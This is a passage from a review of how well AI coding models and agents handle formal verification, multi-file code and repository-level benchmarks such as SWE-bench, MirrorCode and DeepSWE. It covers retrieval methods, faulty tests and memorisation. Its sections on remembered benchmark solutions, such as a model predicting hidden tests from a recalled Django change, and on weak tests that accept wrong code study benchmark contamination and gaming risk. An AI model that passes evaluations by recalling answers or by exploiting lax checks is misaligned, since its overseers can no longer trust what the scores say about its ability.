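If each function passed 58% of the time, independently of the others, a program with 3.2 functions, the DafnyCOMP average, would pass about 17% of the time. The actual scores are much lower, so the number of functions alone doesn't explain them. Xu and colleagues suggest that the number of possible dependencies grows with the square of the number of functions. In a chain, though, each function passes its output only to the next, so five functions have four links, even though they form ten pairs.

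The older benchmarks also set an easier task. DafnyBench (Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues, 2024) leaves the contracts in place. The model adds only hints that help the checker complete its proof, such as loop invariants, conditions that stay true each time a loop repeats. The model can also see the checker's error messages and try again.

| Test | What the model must write | Error messages from the checker? | Best score |
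|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, original test | Proof hints | Yes | 68% |
| DafnyBench, later models | Proof hints | Yes | About 89% |
| 110 small programs from Faria and colleagues, up to five attempts | Contracts and proof hints | No | 57.3% |
| The same 110 programs, up to eight rounds of repair | Contracts and proof hints | Yes | 98.2% |
| DafnyCOMP (2025), eight attempts | Contracts for linked functions | No | 7.0% |

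The 89% comes from a retest described in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 7.0% on DafnyCOMP, could clearly use Dafny, since it reached 86% on DafnyBench in *DafnyPro* (2026) with up to ten attempts and extra help with proofs.

Faria and colleagues provide the closest comparison to DafnyCOMP, because their models also had to write contracts. A combination of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 solved 50.9% of the programs at the first attempt. Four more independent attempts added only about six percentage points, while using error messages as feedback brought the total to 98.2%. The lack of feedback may therefore explain much of the difficulty models had with DafnyCOMP. However, most of Faria and colleagues' programs are short exercises built around one main function, and the 2026 version of DafnyCOMP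 reports that the difficulty persists when models use more computation at test time.

The DafnyCOMP functions are also harder to verify. The median program needs seven loop invariants, compared with an average of two in DafnyBench. A fairer test would score the same functions separately and then together, but the 2025 version gives no separate scores.

The instructions may also have confused the models. The published prompt instructs the model to add missing loop invariants and assertions but keep the preconditions and postconditions unchanged, although the researchers had removed those conditions. The example on the *Local Success Does Not Compose* project page lacks loop invariants as well as contracts, so it is not entirely clear what the models received.

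Xu and colleagues sorted 900 failures by type, using automated analysis and checking a tenth of the results by hand.

- In 39.2%, a contract was too weak, too strong or inconsistent with the contracts around it, as in the `digitSum` example.
- In 21.7%, the contracts or proof hints didn't match the code. One model added an assertion that zero is at least one.
- In 14.1%, the proof broke down over several steps, for example because a condition failed to stay true as a loop repeated.
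- The remaining 25.0% included syntax errors and cases where the checker ran out of time.

Only the first type is clearly about combining functions. The others can happen inside a single function, and in most of the published examples they do. DafnyCOMP is reasonable evidence that missing guarantees between functions are a common cause of failure, but not that they explain most of the drop.

### Results from newer agents

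Results from 2026 make it look unlikely that the failures point to a basic limit in how current models are built, contrary to what Xu and colleagues argued in 2025.

In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), Kan, Kan and Ertel asked Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, to prove mathematical statements one at a time. The agent had up to 30 attempts at each statement, and after each failed attempt the system returned the step that had failed and what was left to prove. The agent proved all 4,257 statements in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. It also proved all 217 statements about parts of Rust's standard library, including tools that prevent the kind of clash between two copies of `add_credit` described above.

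Iris is public, so the model may have seen many of the original proofs in training. But the model also proved 72 statements that nobody had yet transferred to a newer version of Iris in a different proof language. The more important limitation is that people had already written the statements, and so had decided what each part should guarantee. In DafnyCOMP, models must make those decisions themselves.

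*Vero* is closer to ordinary programming, because agents have to write the code as well as the proofs. Each of its 43 repositories has several files and comes with data types, function interfaces and formal requirements. A requirement can involve several functions. In a small ledger example, if an account doesn't exist, creating it and then reading its balance must give zero. This requirement depends on the functions that check whether an account exists, create it and read its balance.

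With a limit of 90 minutes per repository, GPT-5.5 completed 27 of the 43 repositories, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8, and Claude Sonnet 5 completed 2. The Claude models were often still writing proofs when time ran out. Code with an unfinished proof may still be correct, so these scores are a lower limit on how often the programs were correct.

Ye and colleagues also examined which requirements the agents failed to prove. Within a repository, whether a requirement referred to several functions or to another file made little difference to the failure rate. Requirements that called the same function repeatedly failed 11.7 percentage points more often than others, and those that used a definition supplied with the repository failed 14.9 points more often. The highest failure rate, 47.1%, was for requirements that an output cover or account for all the relevant inputs, which an agent can't establish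 by looking at one call.

The agents also did worse on requirements that needed longer chains of reasoning. Ye and colleagues measured these chains by counting how many supporting results each requirement needed in sequence in one set of successful proofs. When the other set-ups wrote both code and proofs, they proved 83.9% of the requirements that needed no supporting results and 50.6% of those that needed a chain of four or more. These agents had more trouble finding the invariants that many functions share and building long arguments from them than they had with cross-file dependencies, which were not much of an obstacle by themselves.

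## Does showing the model more of the repository help?

Showing a model code from the rest of the repository usually helps it write a function, mainly because it no longer has to guess the names and inputs of code in other files. In PolyCodeEval, a fairly simple search of the repository raised GPT-5.4's full-pass rate on functions by about 23 percentage points. More elaborate searches have added much less, and even agents that can open every file sometimes misread what they find.

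### Ways to supply context

The simplest method is similarity search. It cuts the repository into pieces, compares each piece with the opening line and description of the missing function, and puts the closest matches in the prompt. One measure of similarity is the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words two pieces share divided by the number that appear in either. Two pieces with 6 shared words and 24 distinct words between them score 0.25. Other searches use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to pieces of code so that related pieces get similar lists.

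The code that a function depends on may not look like the function, though. In the Python project PyFilesystem, `iteratepath` uses `normpath` to tidy up a file path before splitting it into its components. *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* reports that an embedding search missed `normpath`. The search kept only the five closest matches, and `normpath` scored 0.592 when it needed at least 0.792 to be included.

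Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *RepoCoder*, proposed using the model's own guess to improve the search:

1. Search the repository with the unfinished code.
2. Have the model draft the missing code, using the search results.
3. Search again, with part of the draft added to the query.
4. Have the model write the code again, using the new results.

An incorrect draft can still help the second search. In one example, the model called a function from COLMAP, a tool for building 3D models from photos, with plausible but incorrect inputs. The call was similar enough to the real one for the second search to find the correct inputs.

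RepoCoder searches the repository for relevant code, then searches again using the model's draft. On 373 Python functions, GPT-3.5 solved 23.3% with only the code in the same file, 38.3% after one search and 42.6% after two. Further rounds didn't help. Searching with part of the correct answer also gave 42.6%, so a better draft would probably not have improved the search. RepoCoder works less well in repositories with little repeated code, because it mostly finds examples to imitate. In tests on single lines and function calls, less than 10% of the useful pieces of code came from files that the target file imports.

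A dependency graph records which parts of a program call, import or contain others. A search can follow these links to code that shares no words with the target. DyCoder, introduced in *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph*, has a language model pick a few promising functions, read them one at a time, and add the functions they call to the list of candidates. It stops after ten steps. In the PyFilesystem example, the search can reach `normpath` because two functions that resemble `iteratepath` call it.

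A coding agent can also search for text and open files itself. It can change its search in response to what it finds, but it has to judge when it has read enough. In *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026), one OpenAI agent read an average of 3.2 files per task.

### A simple search works well for functions

Yang and colleagues compared RepoCoder with two newer methods, HCP and AlignCoder, on all 2,324 PolyCodeEval functions. HCP retrieves code and removes the less useful parts, while AlignCoder writes several drafts and searches with a specially trained model. In direct generation, the model works from the prompt alone.

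| Method | GPT-5.4 full-pass rate | Claude Sonnet 4.6 full-pass rate | DeepSeek-V4 Pro full-pass rate | Tokens used with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 48.8% | 40.4% | 50.7% | 17.6 million |
| RepoCoder (2023) | 71.7% | 58.7% | 65.9% | 182.5 million |
| HCP (2025) | 68.9% | 43.2% | 56.0% | 97.1 million |
| AlignCoder (2025) | 50.3% | 59.4% | 36.7% | 62.1 million |

RepoCoder is the oldest and simplest of the three methods, but neither newer method beat it with GPT-5.4 or DeepSeek. AlignCoder did slightly better than RepoCoder with Sonnet but lowered DeepSeek's score by 14 points, so a method that helps one model can harm another.

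With GPT-5.4, RepoCoder used 10.4 times as many tokens as direct generation and cost $370 instead of $46. The extra $324 works out to about 61 cents for each additional correct function. HCP cost $165 and produced nearly as many correct functions as RepoCoder, so each additional correct function from using RepoCoder instead of HCP cost about $3.15.

RepoCoder helped mostly by getting more code to compile. GPT-5.4's build rate rose from 63.5% to 85.4%. If the functions that built had passed their tests at the same rate as before, the full-pass rate would have risen to about 66%, roughly three-quarters of the actual gain. Wrong names, types and imports are common causes of build failures, and a model can avoid these errors when it is shown the correct ones.

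The gain was 22 to 32 points in Java, Go, C++ and JavaScript, but GPT-5.4 gained nothing in Python (42.5% without RepoCoder and 42.1% with it). The reason is unclear. Le-Anh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Treat Code as Natural Language*, also found little benefit from RepoCoder on two Python benchmarks. RepoCoder raised GPT-4.1 mini's pass@1 from 21.6% to 22.2% on RepoExec and lowered it from 19.7% to 17.5% on DevEval. The best method in the same tests reached 43.6% on RepoExec and 31.9% on DevEval, so context can still help with Python functions.

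GPT-5.4 solves between 88% and 97% of HumanEval+'s short exercises with one attempt, so RepoCoder recovers about half of the drop to PolyCodeEval's real functions. This gives a rough idea of how much of the drop comes from missing context.

But cross-file dependencies may explain less than half, because context also helps with functions that have none. Liang and colleagues used an embedding search to find similar functions in the same project and gave them to GPT-4o as examples. Its pass@1 rose from 23.6% to 44.6% on REPOCOD functions that use no other project code. The examples probably showed the model how the project handles inputs and errors, which the descriptions left out.

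### Finding the right code adds less than expected

In tests by Le-Anh, Nguyen and colleagues, similarity searches missed 40% to 60% of the code that functions needed. Their alternative, Hydra, searches only the target file and the files it imports. A small model trained on public Python code estimates which functions, classes and variables in those files the missing function will use. Hydra then adds five similar functions as examples of how to use that code.

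On RepoExec, the dependency search found 92% of the needed code, while a keyword search found 54%. But pass@1 for a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, rose only from 20.8% with the keyword search to 22.0% with the dependency search, and to 23.3% when Hydra combined the two. Indexing whole functions instead of fixed-size pieces of files made a bigger difference, raising pass@1 with the keyword search from 14.0% to 20.8%.

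The gain may be small because only about 11% of what the dependency search returned was needed, and because many functions had more than one problem. With an even smaller model, Hydra produced fewer errors from nonexistent names but more failed assertions, where the code runs and gives the wrong answer. Some functions that used to crash may now run to the end and fail a test instead.

Larger models have benefited more from dependency searches, at least in some tests. DyCoder averaged 47.0% on CoderEval's Python functions across three models, compared with 40.7% for the best earlier graph method. On DevEval, the figures were 40.8% and 38.0%. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, DyCoder solved 46.9% of DevEval using both similarity and dependency searches, 35.7% without the similarity search, and 22.9% without the dependency search.

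A project can also depend on code outside its repository. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (Le-Anh, Le Hai and colleagues, 2026) introduced CrossCoder, which adds the source code of installed libraries to the graph. In one task, a library function took an input called `baseurl`. Hydra hadn't shown the model the library's code, so the model wrote `base_url` and the program crashed. CrossCoder avoided this error and beat Hydra by 0.4 to 6.3 points of pass@1, depending on the model and benchmark.

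Most of CrossCoder's advantage came from other sources, though. Removing the library code lowered scores by less than one point, as did stopping the search from following links to more distant code. Removing the step where the model plans which existing code to use lowered scores by 0.4 to 2.9 points.

Even a near-ideal search of the repository may not improve results much. When Liang and colleagues used the correct solution as part of the search query, GPT-4o's pass@1 on REPOCOD rose only from 27.0% to 28.6%. The model scored 22.8% when given the functions that the solution calls and a short stretch of the code before the missing function, compared with 26.8% when given the rest of the file. The current file apparently contains useful information beyond the solution's dependencies.

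Timing may also matter, since most of these methods supply all the context before the model starts its final version. *Adaptive Critical Token-Aware Retrieval for Repository-Level Code Generation* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead searches for context while the model is writing, at tokens where a mistake would make the rest of the function wrong. In one example, a model that had to remove the oldest item from a cache wrote `self` where the correct code had `next`, then built the rest of the function around the wrong object. About 5% to 11% of tokens were critical in this sense. Searching at these points improved on earlier methods by 8.4% on RepoExec and 15.4% on CoderEval. These gains are relative, so an 8.4% improvement would raise a score of 40% to about 43%.

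### Files show a split between agents

A model can also get useful context from the code around a function in the same file. Yang and colleagues compared 1,891 functions that models wrote both alone and as part of a whole file. They tested each function by itself in the original repository, so mistakes elsewhere in the generated file didn't affect the result. Writing the whole file raised the full-pass rate from 50.1% to 55.0% for GPT-5.4 and from 40.2% to 51.6% for Sonnet 4.6. Both differences are much larger than chance would explain. Some of the benefit may come from the whole-file prompt, which was more detailed.

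Agents that could open the rest of the repository had mixed results on whole files. Codex with GPT-5.4 completed 76.7% of files, compared with 55.3% for the same model working from a prompt alone. Its build rate was also higher, at 88.0% compared with 70.7%, which accounts for a little under two-thirds of the improvement. The rest came from files that compiled in both settings but behaved correctly only with the agent. In Python, for example, slightly fewer of Codex's files built, but the full-pass rate rose from 38.5% to 61.5%.

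Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 showed no such gain. It completed 56.7% of files, while Sonnet alone completed 57.3%. The agent used 20 times as many tokens and cost $61 instead of $17.

Yang and colleagues examined a sample of Claude Code's failures. Besides the 20 attempts that stopped abnormally or ran out of time, some ended with functions still unwritten. The agent also confused input types, called functions that didn't exist and misread the structure of values that other code returned. Access to the repository had led it to use more of the existing code, sometimes incorrectly.

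Without those 20 attempts, Claude Code would score higher than Sonnet alone, but that comparison probably favors Claude Code because the excluded tasks may have been harder than average. A longer time limit might have helped. The two agents also ran different models, so we can't tell from the results whether Codex searches better or GPT-5.4 makes better use of what it reads.

### Why a skeleton helps with tests but not with building

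In PolyCodeEval, giving agents a repository skeleton helped each one produce five more repositories that passed every test, out of 58. But the number that built successfully fell from 43 to 36 for Claude Code and from 37 to 35 for Codex.

The skeleton shows which files and functions the program needs, so an agent is less likely to leave out a feature or put it in the wrong place. However, it also fixes the interfaces between those files and functions. Suppose an agent writes a function that returns a list, but the code that calls it needs a single value. An agent that started from an empty folder could change either side, but one given a skeleton has to make both sides fit the interface it was given. A mismatch can stop the whole repository from compiling.

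This would explain why fewer Java repositories built successfully when the model was given a skeleton, but not why more Go repositories did, since Go also has a strict compiler.

The skeleton also more than doubled the total cost for both agents, from $15 to $37 for Codex and from $49 to $103 for Claude Code.

### Do long inputs get in the way?

Adding code to a prompt could hurt as well as help. A model's attention mechanism assigns weights to the parts of its input, and the weights add up to one. Irrelevant code could therefore take weight away from relevant code, an effect researchers call diluted attention.

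The clearest evidence comes from small, older models. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on problems with unrelated essays inserted between the relevant facts and the question. The models could usually still repeat the facts, but their accuracy on the problems fell sharply.

Results on code are less consistent. *RepoReasoner* (2026) tested whether models could predict the output of code from a repository, with either 10,000 or 30,000 tokens of retrieved context. With the longer context, Qwen-2.5-14B's pass@1 rose from 36.0% to 40.3%, but the score of Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B, a version specialised for code, fell from 40.4% to 37.8%. DeepSeek-R1 also did slightly worse. *RepoReasoner* attributes these declines to diluted attention, although the lower scores alone can't establish the cause.

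Long inputs can also shorten a model's reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B used 24% fewer reasoning tokens on programming problems when the input was long, and gpt-oss-120b used 33% fewer. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 87% to 85% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 89% to 88% for gpt-oss-120b. But the problems were self-contained, so the models didn't have to connect facts from different parts of the input.

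Models may perform worse on tasks that require such connections before the context reaches their advertised limit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 test of how well nine models understood long code. Performance fell substantially beyond 32,000 tokens, although the models' advertised limits ranged from 128,000 to one million. The review recommends that teams run the same tasks several times with each of several amounts of context, because results depend on the model and the task.

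Comparing short tasks with long ones can exaggerate the effect of input length, because long tasks are often harder in other ways. *ProgramDistill* (2026) separates length from these other difficulties. Its agents restore missing parts of web apps, and the deeper tasks require more repairs that depend on each other. From the shallowest tasks to the deepest, scores fell by 58.4 points among runs that averaged 40,000 to 80,000 tokens per step, and by 31.5 points among runs that averaged 120,000 to 200,000. Scores also kept falling after the fourth level of depth, though context length stopped growing much. Long inputs may have done some harm, but combining dependent repairs was a major difficulty even when input length stayed similar.

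### Missing information and failures to use it

A failure comes from missing information if supplying that information prevents it. This is true of many build failures in direct generation, the errors with nonexistent names that Hydra reduced, and the misnamed library input that CrossCoder corrected. When Claude Code misread existing interfaces, it failed to use information that was available to it. Wrong answers from code that runs can have either cause, since a description may leave out behaviour that the tests expect.

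Agents make the distinction less clear, because they can access the whole repository but may not look in the right place. *LoLBench* (2026) analysed failures by 28 agents on large software systems and divided the blame for each failed solution among its causes. Failing to find all the relevant code accounted for the largest share, ahead of editing errors. In nearly all of these cases, the solution reached some of the right files but missed others. Better search could help, as could checking more carefully what else a change affects.

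*ContextBench* (2026) found that agents that explored widely retrieved more of the relevant code but also more irrelevant code. *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026) cites the same benchmark as evidence of a wide gap between the code agents explore and the code they use.

In some tests, giving current agents information in advance has helped them only slightly. In *SWE Context Bench* (2026), ideal summaries of related work raised the share of tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex resolved from 22.6% to 23.9%. The gain could be due to chance, since *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* found that repeating an identical run changed the result on about 9% of SWE-bench tasks. The summaries may also have left out important details, since the same study found that source code carried about seven times as much useful information for making a change as summaries in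 ordinary language.

Many projects now include a context file, such as `AGENTS.md`, with background and instructions for agents. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no benefit from these files. It also examined several tasks where the agent failed only one to four tests. In one, the agent learned the correct rule from the code but connected the check incorrectly. In another, the program had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent's code waited for a request to fail and then retried. The study attributes these failures to a lack of skill, which seems right for the first, but a clearer instruction might have prevented the second.

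## How well do current agents handle large, multi-file work?

Coding agents can now complete some projects that would take a programmer weeks, and their scores on the best-known repository-level tests have risen quickly. On SWE-Bench Pro, which uses changes from real projects, the best pass rate went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Faulty tasks and memorised answers make the exact scores unreliable, though faulty tasks alone can't explain such a large rise. Agents seem to do best when they can check their work against a precise specification. On newer tests with informal requests or private company code, the best scores are still below 50%.

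### Scores on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

Many of the original SWE-bench tasks had unclear descriptions or unfair tests. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the original tasks, with three people checking each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. When OpenAI stopped using this subset, it reported that the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. By June, Claude Fable 5 led a public leaderboard with 95.0%, according to Digital Applied (2026).

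SWE-Bench Pro uses the same kind of hidden tests but has longer tasks, 731 of which are public. Its solutions average 120 lines, according to Datacurve, which publishes a competing benchmark. That is nearly four times the average for the original SWE-bench.

When Scale AI published the first SWE-Bench Pro results in 2025, GPT-5 led with 23.3%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 at 23.1%. Most top models were already scoring over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best SWE-Bench Pro score reached 80.3% eight months later. LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* attributes that score to Claude Fable 5 and gives 58.6% for GPT-5.5 Pro. Some of the rise may come from better agent software, since Scale AI ran the early models in SWE-Agent, a general-purpose agent.

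### Rebuilding a program without seeing its code

Even a 120-line change leaves most of a repository as it was. *MirrorCode*, which the research group Epoch AI developed with the AI evaluation organisation METR, tests much larger work. An agent has to rebuild an entire program without access to the internet or the original code. Its 25 programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for cryptography and compression.

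The agent can read the program's documentation, see some of the tests, and run the original program on any input to see the output. If the documentation doesn't explain what happens when a file is empty, for example, the agent can run the program on an empty file. But it has to decide for itself how to divide the program into files and functions, and how those should fit together.

Epoch AI counts a program as solved only if its output exactly matches the original program's on every test, and each program has hundreds or thousands of tests. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden, so an agent can't succeed by storing a table of known answers. Scoring is done on a separate system that doesn't contain the original program, so submitted code can't secretly run it.

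The best-known result is for rebuilding gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to do this. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. The best AI versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case in a rarely used date-editing command. Gotree remains unsolved under MirrorCode's rule that every test must pass, but Epoch AI considers the rebuilt program near-perfect.

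This is much better than the PolyCodeEval results for whole repositories suggest. The best agent in that benchmark used an older model, had no original program to run and cost only about 84 cents per repository. Opus 4.7's work on gotree cost roughly 300 times as much, although gotree is only about 6.5 times as long as the average PolyCodeEval repository. Low scores for whole repositories may therefore partly reflect small budgets and few chances to check the work.

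In the first full set of MirrorCode results, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models a year earlier would have scored about 30%. All the models reliably rebuilt the small programs, but none solved any of the largest, although one run on a large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The failed programs typically still passed at least 90% of their tests, much like the repositories in PolyCodeEval.

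Newer models have since overtaken these three. Epoch AI's current leaderboard leaves out the small programs and tests the other 15 in two programming languages, usually Go and the less common Ada. Each attempt can use up to 10 billion tokens and run for up to seven days. Its scores aren't comparable with the original 56%.

The programs that agents were asked to rebuild are open source, so models may have seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some that they did show signs of having memorised. Memorisation probably isn't the main reason for the successes, though it may have contributed.

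For the newest models, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that they helped its engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations". Anthropic chose which successes to describe, so they don't show how often the models fail. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, only some of which involved programming. None of the models met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

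### How faulty tests change scores

OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in at least 82 of the 138 (59.4%). The audit covered only hard tasks, so this percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500.

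The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. One task is to change pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which is not in the task description. A working solution that uses a different function name fails because the import fails before the tests can check the solution.

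In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes one bug in a function, but the original pull request fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

In its later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI used software to flag 286 suspicious tasks and had them reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents assessed the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, software engineers working in groups of five judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its earlier advice to use it.

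Most of these faults lower scores. Overly strict tests reject correct code, vague descriptions omit something the tests require, and misleading descriptions specify the wrong behaviour. But some tests check too little, which raises scores. If a task requires refunds to work in every currency but the tests cover only dollars, an agent can pass with a program that fails in euros. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks, while the AI agents did so in 4.1%. Datacurve found both kinds of error in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro's grading, with 8% false positives (wrong solutions accepted) and 25% false negatives (correct solutions rejected).

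Even so, the faults can't account for the whole rise from 23.3% to 80.3%. Suppose that 30% of the tasks are broken. If the earlier model failed every broken task, it solved about 33% of the sound ones (23.3 divided by 70). If the later model passed every broken task, it solved about 72% of the sound ones (80.3 minus 30, divided by 70). These assumptions give the smallest possible improvement, so the pass rate on sound tasks must have risen by at least about 39 percentage points.

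The 95.0% score on SWE-bench Verified is harder to interpret. Claude Fable 5 failed only 25 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 in which the engineers found serious faults. OpenAI had described such tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person. Some may have been easier than the engineers thought, and a strong model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement from the surrounding code. The model may also have remembered the answers.

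### Remembered solutions

OpenAI began to suspect that its models had memorised answers when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one task, the hidden tests required an option called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django had added this option around version 4.1 and predicted that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

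Strict tests can therefore increase the advantage of memorisation. A programmer who has never seen the original fix might write an equally good one and fail for using a different name, while a model that has memorised the name the tests expect passes.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about the benchmark. GPT-5.2 reproduced the two-line Django fix described in the first section from a fragment of the bug report. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of both a task's description and its fix from the task's ID number alone. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a programmer's comment from the code that a fix had changed.

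These examples prove that models remember some answers, but they don't show how much this affects scores. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* by disguising the repositories in SWE-bench Verified. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near each bug. The programs behaved the same way and still contained the bugs. Agents then tried to fix both the original and disguised versions.

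| Model | Original repositories | Disguised repositories | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Gemini's results cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation, so its drop probably overstates the effect on the full benchmark.

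The new names caused most of the drop in performance. In one Django task, the agent took 37 steps to fix the original version and 217 to fix the disguised one, although it reached the same solution. It spent most of the extra steps navigating the repository.

New names could also make code harder to understand, even for a model that has never seen the project. For example, Django's `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, which no longer suggests a database query. To check for this, Chen and colleagues applied the renaming to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.27% of both the original and renamed versions, which suggests that the drop on older tasks came from lost familiarity.

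This check is fairly weak, though, because 17.27% is only 19 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, disguising the repositories reduced the number of tasks GPT-5.4-mini solved by about a quarter. A proportional loss here would be four or five tasks, which random variation could mask. The experiment could also underestimate the effect of memorisation, because a model might still recognise a disguised bug and remember the idea behind its fix. Familiarity probably adds several points to SWE-bench Verified scores for models like these, but there is no direct estimate for the strongest models.

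Memorisation seems to be less of a problem in SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's early check found fewer and milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word, but the check was done before Claude Fable 5 reached 80.3%. Scale AI found that scores were lower on the benchmark's private company code, with Claude Opus 4.1 falling from 22.7% to 17.8% and GPT-5 from 23.1% to 14.9%. The models were less likely to have seen this code, which may explain the drop, but the company tasks could also be harder.

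### Newer tests with unpublished answers

Datacurve's DeepSWE tries to avoid memorised answers by using 113 new tasks written for 91 existing open-source repositories in five languages. According to Epoch AI, the solutions were never added to the public projects, and people wrote the tests to check what the program does, not how the code is written. For example, one task is to extend the ABS programming language so that `value[start:end:step]` selects every second or third item in a list.

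Solutions in Datacurve's DeepSWE benchmark average 668 lines, over five times as many as in SWE-Bench Pro, yet scores are high. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 58%. Datacurve later corrected some unreliable tests and began grading each solution in a clean environment, but overall pass rates changed little, according to its *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026). By the fall of 2026, the best scores had reached at least 74%, according to results listed by LLM Reference.

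GPT-5.5 scored 70% on DeepSWE, higher than GPT-5.5 Pro's 58.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, even though DeepSWE's solutions are much longer. The comparison is rough because the model versions and settings differ, but it suggests that the quality of a benchmark's tests can affect scores more than the amount of code in its solutions.

Scores are lower when the request is less precise. For *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, asked more than 20 experienced open-source developers to write tasks for projects they maintain. The prompts are informal, and an agent has to work out some of the requirements from the existing code. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra second with 42.8%. These are weighted scores, not pass rates, and a solution gets zero if it fails any essential requirement. The requirements include design as well as behaviour, so a working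 program can still score badly.

Real-SWE uses code from private companies. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38.8% of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra 33.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.2%. One task is to repair a billing system that has stopped charging tax. Some businesses set their own tax rate, others get it from an outside service, and others collect no tax. The system must never charge tax to exempt customers. If the service rejects an address, the system must report the problem but still issue the invoice, and once the customer pays, it must file the sale with the service under the same invoice number.

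Such a task involves several of the difficulties from earlier sections, including interfaces to other systems and rules that apply to every invoice. But Real-SWE has only ten tasks, and each agent tried each task eight times, so 38.8% is 31 successes in 80 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the 95% range would be about 29% to 50%. But attempts at the same task tend to have similar results. In the extreme case where an agent always solved four tasks and always failed the other six, the range would be about 17% to 69%. Specific Labs also licenses private code to build its tests, so it has a commercial interest in showing that public benchmarks aren't enough.

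| Test | What the agent has to work from | Best score given here |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | A detailed description and a public repository | 80.3% |
| DeepSWE | A short description and a public repository | At least 74% |
| MirrorCode, first results | Documentation, example tests and a working copy of the program | 56% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | An informal request and a public repository | 45.5% |
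| Real-SWE | A request, a private repository and company services | 38.8% |

The scores in the table come from different models and grading methods, so they can't be used to rank the tests by difficulty. The apparent gap between single-function and multi-file work also depends on the test. On DeepSWE, current agents do about as well on changes of several hundred lines as the best system in PolyCodeEval did on single functions, but they score much lower on FrontierCode 2.0 and Real-SWE.

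### Do larger changes fail more often?

In some tests, models' success rates fall sharply as the required changes get longer. *MobileDev-Bench* (2026) tests models on fixing problems in mobile apps. When a retrieval system chose the files for them, the models solved 14.3% to 16.1% of the problems that people had fixed in ten lines or fewer. They solved at most 1.5% of those that took 51 to 100 lines, and none that took more than 500.

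Agents solve most of the tasks in DeepSWE even though the solutions average 668 lines, so the size of a change isn't a fixed limit. These agents can explore the repository and run code, while the models in *MobileDev-Bench* depended on retrieval. The tasks and models also differ, so we can't tell how much of the improvement over *MobileDev-Bench* comes from those abilities.

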